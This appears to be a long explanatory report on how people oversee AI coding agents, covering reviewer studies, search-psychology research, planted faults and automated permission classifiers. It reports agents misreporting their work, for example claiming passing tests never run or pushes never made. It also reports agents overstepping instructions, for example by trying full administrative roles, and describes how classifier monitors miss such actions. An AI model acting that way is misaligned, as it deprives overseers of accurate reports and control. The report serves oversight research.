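Dissanayake and colleagues studied this problem with 36 people, who did two rounds of three Python tasks with a coding agent. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly faulty in another and silently faulty in the third. The visibly faulty code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem, while the silently faulty code passed the checks.

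Everyone had to pass the checks before handing in their code. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee the code met every requirement. People could reread the brief, edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

In the first round, participants fixed the silent fault in 10 of 36 tasks (28%). They then saw how their first three solutions had done, and fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round. The results varied widely between tasks.

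| Task | What the silent fault did | People who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | Left members out of the second class they attended | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment status | Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Class tags | Left "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate tags | 6 of 12 |
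| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

The missing refunds were the easiest fault to find, probably because most people know what a refund should do to a bill. The fault in the class times was a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than", so a class that ended at ten and another that began at ten became one long class. Any example in which no class began exactly when another ended would have given the right answer.

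In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent fault, people did something beyond the required check. The fault still survived in 43 of the 71, so inaction was seldom the reason people missed it.

| What the person did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran the required check and nothing more | 6 |
| Checked only in general, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
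| Produced evidence of the fault and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, nobody tested a particular requirement. One participant ran the tests and the automatic check and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own code, which left the judgement to the agent. But one person noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried a mix, and saw the code fail.

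People aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better in the second round, though they didn't check more often. In the first round, they recognised the fault in 11 of the 15 tasks where they had produced evidence of it. In the second, they did so in 19 of 20. They may have been readier to take an odd result seriously because they had just seen how well their earlier work had actually done.

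Practice and the artificial setting could also explain some of the improvement. One participant said the feedback made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Developers rarely get feedback this quickly on code they have accepted, so a company can't count on the same improvement.

People who were better at Python also fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who seldom did, so experience with Python seems to have mattered more than experience with agents.

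### Confidence, time and gaze

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault (79%), they chose 4 or 5. People who fixed the fault were only slightly more confident. The average rating for the class times, which only one person in 12 got right, was 4.08.

They also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, which was more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they fixed the fault. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because some people give themselves high marks for everything. A team that wants a warning sign would probably learn more by asking "Did you check this as carefully as you usually do?" than by asking "Are you sure?"

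People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Correcting a fault takes time, and someone who has spotted one has a reason to stay, so the difference doesn't prove that people who missed the fault would have fixed it with five more minutes.

Reviewers also spent a larger share of that time not typing when they fixed the fault (62%) than when they missed it (43%). They may have been reading or thinking. Scoring reviewers by their keystrokes would therefore give some of the best reviewers the lowest scores.

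Gaze was a poor guide to whether someone would fix a silent fault. Across all the tasks with such a fault, people made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed it. But the 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other tended to make more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. A system that used the first pattern to warn individuals would often warn them at the wrong time. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish success from failure either.

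### What a visible failure does for the next task

A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled an AI system citing an article that didn't exist, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it".

People fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after a visible one, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. The gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

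But the 11 tasks came from only six people, so two or three more successes would have changed the finding. Overall, people did about as well on silent faults that came before a visible failure (39%) as on those that came after one (40%). The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

If the effect is real, it will seldom help in ordinary work. An agent that is usually right has normally produced several good results since its last obvious mistake, and by then the overseer's extra care may have worn off.

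This evidence comes from small tasks with planted faults, where participants had little at stake. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if the work were serious. That is believable, but people who think they have checked enough have no reason to check more, and most participants who missed a fault were confident that their code was right.

### The light at Three Mile Island

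Skill and suspicion help much less when the instrument is wrong. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania failed to close, and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators didn't know the valve was open. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, a control room light added to the confusion because it showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

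The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but it showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's actual position. This was arguably worse than having no light, because without one, operators would have known that they didn't know the valve's position. IChemE's *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes, and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate substitute.

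The operators were misled by one sign and lacked the knowledge to understand another. Water in the reactor reached saturation, the point at which it begins to boil at the pressure it is under. They knew about saturation, but nobody had specifically trained them in its dangers, and they didn't recognise its significance when it happened.

After the accident, the US nuclear regulator's action plan called for every licensed plant and licence applicant to show the position of these valves in the control room, according to NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, evaluated one way to check whether a valve is actually shut, in which engineers attach microphone-like sensors to the outside of the valve or a nearby pipe. Steam rushing through an open valve is far louder than the background noise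 around a closed one.

The microphone works because it doesn't depend on the command. If the control system sends the signal but the valve sticks, the light changes and the noise continues.

### What agents report

An agent's final report often indicates that a system is working without establishing that it is. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The report was based on a real health check, but of the old version, which was still running. The new build hadn't started.

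In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". Every action it reported had happened, but the agent had pushed to the project's main repository instead of the branch the pull request was tracking, which was in a contributor's own copy. The pull request hadn't changed, and the user found out because it still showed conflicts.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with their action logs in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims about them. On average, a report referred to about one action in 11. It's reasonable for a report to omit routine steps such as opening files, but a reader who has only the report can't reconstruct much of what happened. When the researchers asked a model to try, its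 lists of actions scored an average of 0.20 against the logs, where 1 is a perfect match.

They also tested whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into six kinds, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

drift = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log,

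where a step fits if it appears in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them. If it reports that it read, edited and tested, the whole report fits the plan and two-thirds of it fits the log. The drift is 1 − 2/3, or one-third.

The median drift was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55). This suggests that reports describe the work least accurately in the sessions where the plan is also a poor guide to what the agent did.

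Some of this correlation may arise because the researchers measured both the departure from the plan and the drift from the same log, and a log with unusual contents can raise both numbers. The correlation remained after they adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report. The six kinds are also too crude to distinguish editing the wrong file from editing the right one.

One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes, but its log ended with a command that only displays their status. A third reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no such action.

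Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that 35.3% of the agent's claims had no support in the log, but they draw no conclusions from that figure because the measure behind it failed a check. They used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then judged 99 claims by hand. The model and the hand check agreed only 56% of the time, mostly because the model judged too many claims to be supported (67%, compared with 36% by hand).

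Yang and colleagues had people judge the claims instead. One researcher compared 435 reports with the conversations and tool records behind them, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57 reports. They counted a claim against the agent only if evidence contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established, so being untested wasn't enough by itself.

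The researchers warn that 37% describes their sample and isn't an estimate for the whole collection. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection, which comes from developers who chose to publish their sessions, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently.

Yang and colleagues also studied the kinds of false claims agents make, using 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, sometimes alongside real edits and passing checks. Less often, the agent had misreported a number or a result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or given an unproven cause for a bug. Users may notice a feature that doesn't work sooner than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the false claims that nobody challenges.

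Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions, which overlaps with the same collection. They counted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23% of these, the agent had misreported its own work.

That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even as developers objected less often overall. But when Tang and colleagues looked at code editor agents and terminal agents separately, the rise wasn't statistically significant in either group. Terminal agents misreport more often and make up more of the later sessions, so the shift toward them may explain much of the increase.

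Few of the logs show how an episode ended. In the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without being asked in 3%. In 91%, it did so after the developer objected, which a developer who believes the agent's report won't do.

### Stated reasoning

Reading an agent's reasoning may not be enough to check its report, because the same model writes both and its reasoning may not show how it reached a decision. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two 2023 studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. Turpin and colleagues, for example, showed models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

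The studies show that a sensible explanation is weak evidence about why a model did something. They tested models that are now old on single questions, so they can't show how often a current agent's reasoning misleads during a long job.

Reasoning describes intentions, which is the more practical problem for an overseer. An agent may honestly write that it will run the tests next, but the overseer can only find out whether it did by checking the log. In the dispute over "Read 3 files", the developer who used the reasoning to catch skipped steps still had to compare it with the agent's actions.

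There is often little reasoning to compare. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate record of the agent's thinking, and the typical entry was 40 characters, about one short sentence.

### Marking what somebody has checked

A designer can give the developer something like the microphone by showing the agent's account beside what checks found, and labeling each. An invented summary for the billing function might look like this.

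| The agent's account | What software checked |
|---|---|
| Refunds now reduce the balance | Test member with 50 approved and 50 refunded: expected 0, got 50 |
| All tests pass | 14 tests passed on the current version; none includes a refund |
| Pushed to the pull request | The pull request still ends with yesterday's change |
| A stale cache caused the old error | Not checked |

The right-hand column has to come from running the code or querying the server. If the agent fills it in, the column has the same problem as the light. The green ticks in the redesigned Magentic-UI trace had this weakness. People who missed errors with that trace were more confident than those who missed them with the old one.

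Showing the expected balance beside the actual one should help someone who would otherwise overlook the 50 or blame her own example. A developer who doesn't know the billing system would also need to see the consequence, for instance that members with refunds will be billed the full amount. The pilots who looked at VNAV ALT might have benefited from similar help.

The "not checked" entry matters as much as the others, because people can easily take a blank to mean that all is well. Yang and colleagues want each claim to name the version it concerns, the conditions of the test, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. One of their agents tested a plugin for 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next try. A more accurate report would have included the short test's result and the fact that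 nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result that has no action in the log to verify it. In their example, software could have marked "All tests pass" just by finding that no test had run. Nobody has yet tested the paired columns or these marks in a trial, so nobody knows whether they would lead people to reject more faulty work.

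Software can also compare each claim with the log in more detail. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that flagged 87% of the claims their annotators had judged false or unsupported, and 91% of its flags were right. That is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but the detector still misses about one bad claim in eight. A designer therefore shouldn't label the unflagged claims "verified", though "no problem found" would be accurate.

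A result can also pass its check and still be wrong if the check is faulty. If an agent misreads the brief and then writes both the function and its test, the test will pass and the mistake will look correct in the right-hand column. The expected result should therefore come from the brief or the user, like the line in the plan stating that a member with a full refund owes nothing.

Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that decide what they accept, merge or deploy, because checking every claim would make the summary long enough for people to skip. One agent in their study reported 14 outstanding to-do items when there were 10, and correcting an error like that can usually wait. But before anyone relies on a report that a security fix is live, the screen should show which version the server is running.

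## What keeps people checking over time?

A summary that separates what software checked from what the agent claims helps only if the overseer still reads it after months of use. By then she may have gone weeks without seeing a serious fault. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even when they are looking hard for it.

### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, prevalence being another word for base rate.

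Wolfe's team suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" gradually stop searching sooner. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that some people do see the target but have already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 adults to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools each group missed.

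| | Tool in 50% of pictures | Tool in 10% | Tool in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |

A few seconds' delay before an approved action takes effect might let people catch slips like these. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, point out that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct an answer or had to confirm it. Finding a missing subtraction in a diff is surely one of the harder ones.

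Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained many misses in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of rarity at a hospital's breast screening service. They slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, spread over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the service had missed.

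The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways. But lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists thought the patients in the clinic were real and so had more reason to be careful there.

People miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players seemed to adjust to how often each kind of item appeared. An overseer who often catches badly named variables could therefore still be poor at catching something as rare as a deleted table.

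*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before they reported one, and this shift was about as large in professionals as in novices. Their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results.

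If that is the main cause, an overseer can catch more faults by objecting more readily, but she will also stop more sound work. This is often not worth it when serious faults are rare.

### False threats in real bags

Airports make threats less rare by adding fake ones, using a system called threat image projection (TIP). In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing TIP. Many countries now require it.

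While a screener examines an X-ray of a passenger's bag, the machine sometimes adds a prerecorded image of a threat, such as a gun or a bomb. A message tells her it was a test if she reports it, or that she missed it if she doesn't report it within a set time. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a third message, shown when she reports a threat but the machine hadn't added one, which lets her know that whatever worried her is really in the bag.

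TIP records every result. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). TIP thus makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and measures their performance.

Some evidence from airports suggests that threat image projection (TIP) works. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection improved at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. The airports that adopted TIP may have changed other things as well. TIP performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check which settings work best.

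In their own experiments, Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display in ten. They then mixed in 50 extra displays that always had a T, and circled it after the student answered. With these planted targets, the students found more of the real Ts, and their few false alarms didn't become more common.

The benefit didn't spread to other targets. When students looked for both Ts and Os but only Ts were planted, they got no better at finding Os. In an eye-tracking version with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, but the students looked at about the same number of letters before giving up. Planted targets seem to teach people where to look more than they make them search thoroughly.

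Planted targets can also cause false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe report that the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen trials, but they also cite studies in which bursts made cytologists and baggage screeners better at telling targets from non-targets.

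Chen and Howe tested a stronger version for breast screening. In the usual Australian method, two people read every scan. In theirs, one person read each scan and used the time saved to read extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with tumour-like shapes, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets. In an earlier experiment with letters, people took about 23 seconds to decide that an image was clear under the new method, compared with 13.5 under the usual one.

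Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial of planted targets, but they were comparing them with a second reader. That is a demanding standard, and most developers don't have a second reader for every diff.

Feedback can also backfire. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people who learned after every case whether they had been right became even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A review tool that congratulated a developer on each correct approval could have the same effect. Feedback on planted faults, and on real ones that turn up later, would be better.

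### Planting faults in an agent's work

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in agents' output to see whether overseers catch them. The airport method needs some changes to work for agents, because their output can take effect as soon as someone approves it.

A planted fault has to be harmless even if the overseer approves it. Evans and colleagues gave their scans fictitious names and numbers and kept the readings out of official records. A coding tool could show a developer a faulty copy of a change and swap in the original as soon as she answers. For a permission prompt, it could display a dangerous command that isn't connected to anything. The tool also has to show her any fault she missed straight away. Otherwise she may build on code that she thinks she has approved.

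Choosing which faults to plant is harder. If the benefit is as narrow as it was for Ts and Os, planting dangerous commands won't help anyone notice missing refunds. A team could plant faults its agents have made before, including ones that passed every test, and keep adding new ones. Becker and colleagues think varied examples from one broad category might help people find others in that category, but nobody has shown this yet.

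An invented example shows roughly how much time planted faults take. Suppose a developer reviews 50 changes a week, and one in 100 has a serious fault. Adding two planted faults a week raises the share of faulty changes to about one in 20. If her catch rate rises by eight percentage points, about as much as in the eye-tracking experiment, she will catch one extra real fault every 25 weeks. Over those 25 weeks, she will spend about eight hours on the planted faults, at ten minutes each. That time is well spent on software that sends out bills, but not on a prototype.

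The planted faults would also show how good the team's reviews are, though they measure one person's much less precisely. If the developer catches 12 of 20 planted faults in ten weeks, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If ten developers together catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. A manager should therefore use the results to judge the team's review process rather than to rank its members.

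Mitchell and colleagues would use a missed canary to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. For example, a developer who loses pay for missing canaries will learn to recognize them.

### Meeting failures in training

An organisation can also show people the automation's failures before they start work. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a decision aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could be wrong. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant plant data each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

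People who had experienced failures during training checked more of the data than people who had only been warned about them, but still less than they needed to. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who had checked least, though some people checked too little and didn't make that mistake. The study had 24 participants, too few to show whether the training prevents such mistakes.

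It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. The extra care that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after a visible failure may have worn off within a task or two. Planted faults have the advantage of recurring.

Experiencing failures also does little to help overseers who can't judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep the skills they need to evaluate its output. For example, a developer might write a billing function by hand now and then.

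### Checking that someone is watching

Other systems monitor the overseer. Some cars and lorries have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, and an alarm sounds if the driver closes them or looks away from the road for too long.

Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) studied a camera system in an Australian lorry fleet that used eyelid position and other signs to identify drowsiness. At first the system recorded drowsy episodes without alerting the drivers. Episodes fell by 66% from this baseline when it began to warn drivers with sounds and vibrations, and by 95% when managers also contacted drivers about them. The study counted drowsy episodes rather than crashes, but it is good evidence that monitoring can change behaviour on the road, especially when the employer also responds.

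OpenAI built a simpler check into Operator, the browser agent it launched in January 2025. On sensitive sites such as email, a feature called watch mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI kept watch mode when it moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent that July. The feature ensured that somebody had the page open, but that is weaker evidence of attention than a camera image of their eyes.

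A research model called RelEYEance uses gaze to infer whether people are relying too much on an AI system, and so accepting wrong advice, or too little, and so rejecting good advice. That would be far more useful than knowing only that someone's eyes are open, but training or testing such a model requires knowing which advice was right. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, gaze was also a poor guide to who would fix a silent fault.

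People can also watch without paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and their minds tended to wander more when targets were rare. In most of the analyses, the rarity of the targets did little more to explain the misses once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

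Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind wandering explains the whole prevalence effect, and their evidence comes from people's own reports during a simple task. But the participants answered every trial, so a system like watch mode would have counted them as present throughout.

Even accurate gaze tracking may not make people search better. Becker and colleagues cite two studies in which eye trackers showed people which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at. The people didn't search more thoroughly, and they missed just as many rare targets. In another study, filming people improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

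The loss of privacy is easier to see. A lorry's camera records a driver doing a dangerous job, while a developer's webcam may also record her home, her family and every moment she looks tired. Her employer could later use the data to assess her performance. Software could process the images on her computer and keep only the moments when it paused the agent, but she would still be on camera all day. That is hard to justify for routine code. Using the webcam might be reasonable for short periods when an agent is doing something irreversible and someone has to be ready to stop it.

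### Time, workload and authority

Slowing people down has mostly failed to reduce misses in search experiments, although it is an obvious remedy if people miss faults because they are rushed. Chen and Howe report that making people search for longer didn't reduce misses in a difficult task, and Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which "speeding tickets" for quick answers left miss rates fairly high. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of the prevalence effect between studies with and without time limits.

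A minimum review time, which Shavit and colleagues raised as a possibility, may therefore just make people wait. Overseers do need enough time, since no one can properly review a 1,000-line change in two minutes, but they also need something specific to do in that time, such as working through a case with a refund.

Workload affects how long people can keep checking carefully. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on security research, describes a study of TIP results from airport checkpoints. When workload was high, screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes. The initial drop was only 2%, but the rate fell faster as the shift went on. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and their decline was much steeper. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and sharing long tasks between several people. The airport figures suggest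 that breaks should depend on how busy someone has been as well as how long she has worked.

A second reviewer doesn't always help. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which, when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues say the evidence on second readers is mixed and the cost may be prohibitive. A second reviewer will probably add more if she checks something different, for example by running the function while the first reviewer reads it.

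Authority matters mainly after someone has noticed a fault. At Enbridge, an operator at the receiving terminal said he had warned of a leak, but his colleagues restarted the pipeline anyway. Giving him the power to stop the pumps might have prevented much of the spill, though it wouldn't have made him better at spotting leaks.

Hospitals provide some evidence on a larger scale. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) worked with intensive care units in Michigan to reduce infections from catheters placed in large veins. Staff used a checklist and could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Within three months, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero. The units changed several practices at once and the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much the power to stop a doctor contributed. A skipped step is also much easier to see than a fault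 in code that looks finished.

An overseer may have the power to refuse and still have good reasons not to use it. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and to choose overseers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved. Most developers who use coding agents do benefit, because they need the work for their own deadlines and every fault they find delays them.

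## What is left for people when software does the watching?

Planted faults, breaks and cameras are ways to keep a person checking work that is nearly always fine. Several coding products now give most of that checking to a second AI model and call a person only when that model flags a problem. People then make fewer decisions, but most of them are harder than answering a permission prompt.

### How the classifier decides

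Claude Code's auto mode runs each tool call through a fixed series of checks, which Anthropic describes in its guide to permission modes. It applies the user's own rules first and blocks any action she has banned. It then allows most file reads, and edits to files in the project folder, without review. The rest, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier.

The first version of the classifier worked in two stages, according to Anthropic. A fast yes-or-no filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The model then reasoned through whatever the filter had flagged, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share that got past the classifier rose from 6.6% to 17%.

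The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the code's shared history.

After a block, the agent usually tries something safer. Anthropic describes a case where the classifier stopped an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts come back.

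The classifier wouldn't examine the faulty edit behind the missing refunds. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can review them later with version control.

### Where other products stand

Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August 2026, starting with new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made a similar feature its recommended default on 29 May, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

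OpenAI and Microsoft have been more cautious. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, advises users to start most tasks in a mode that asks for their approval. Users who want automated review have to enable it in the settings. Manual permissions are still the default for Copilot in Microsoft's editor VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

| | Default reviewer | When automated review is on and the software objects |
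|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Software | The agent tries another way, and a person decides after repeated blocks |
| Cursor | Software | The agent tries another way or asks the user |
| Codex | The user | The agent tries a safer way or asks the user |
| VS Code with Copilot | The user | The user decides every time |

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. All the sessions came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The grading model scored harm from 0 to 10, with 0 for harm such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the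 action.

The two percentages cover harm at level 7 or above, but auto mode also did better at every other level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. In the following invented example, the two modes are equally safe but still produce these same percentages.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
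| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 476 | 1,250 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 30 | 30 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The pipeline might flag more auto mode sessions because they run longer, or because it reacts to attempts that the classifier then blocks. The distortion could also go the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind there were or how many it flagged.

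Users also chose their own mode, sometimes because of the risk. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*. One of them, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. If many users do the same, there are more chances to delete production data in manual sessions than in auto mode sessions, however careful the user is.

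The grading may favour auto mode too. The harms most likely to get past the classifier are those the user seems to have agreed to but hasn't. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would count those harms as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%.

A fair comparison would assign the modes at random and grade a random sample of all sessions. For now, the experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence for auto mode, because people and software judged the same commands.

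### Setting limits in advance

Users can still decide beforehand what an agent may not do, but some limits hold more firmly than others. In Claude Code, a deny rule stops an action before it reaches the classifier, and nothing the user says later overrides it. An ask rule for particular commands always prompts the user. The user can also tell the agent not to push code until she has reviewed it, but Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that the classifier can lose such a limit when the software condenses a long conversation. A limit that has to last all night should therefore be set as a rule.

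Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health also stop auto mode from approving messages to other people. A ban doesn't require anyone to pay attention later. In Yan's experiment, people mostly chose "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the overreach when prompted.

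To write a good rule, a person needs to know what it would block. A tool could run the proposed rule against last month's action log and list the actions it would have blocked.

She also needs to see which limits are in force. In a forum thread, *Run mode not respected*, a Cursor user complained about a pre-ticked box in an approval prompt. Anyone who clicked "Run" without unticking it switched to automated review, even if they had chosen a fixed list of permitted commands. Cursor conceded that this wasn't clear enough about consent, but said risky commands would still go through safety checks.

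### Answering the few questions that get through

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach. Software reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about the other three. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would ask a question about every 17 hours. Cursor's users get questions more often, since about 7% of chats include at least one interruption (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*).

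Someone who gets a question this rarely probably hasn't been following the work, so she needs to see what she originally asked for, the exact command, what it would change, and why the software blocked it. In the billing case, "read-only access requested, full administrator role attempted" would give her most of that information.

Claude Code hasn't always shown this much. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a block notice that leaves out the command and a list of recent denials that shows the agent's own description of a shell command. The user has to find the command itself in the transcript. In most sessions, the stated reason was just "Blocked by classifier". Anthropic's newer guide to permission modes describes a reason that usually names the rule involved, such as data exfiltration (sending data somewhere it shouldn't go).

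An answer should also cover no more than the user meant to allow. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, approving a denied action in Codex permits one retry of exactly that action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. In Claude Code, a user who wants to lift a block on a force-push has to name the branch, not just say "you can force-push."

Some agents work with nobody available to approve their actions. Cursor's cloud agents never request approval, because each runs on its own machine. When Claude Code runs unattended and reaches its limit on blocked actions, it skips the blocked action and keeps working. The user then needs a list of blocked actions with the finished work, because one of them may have been a test that the agent couldn't run.

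### Reviewing finished work

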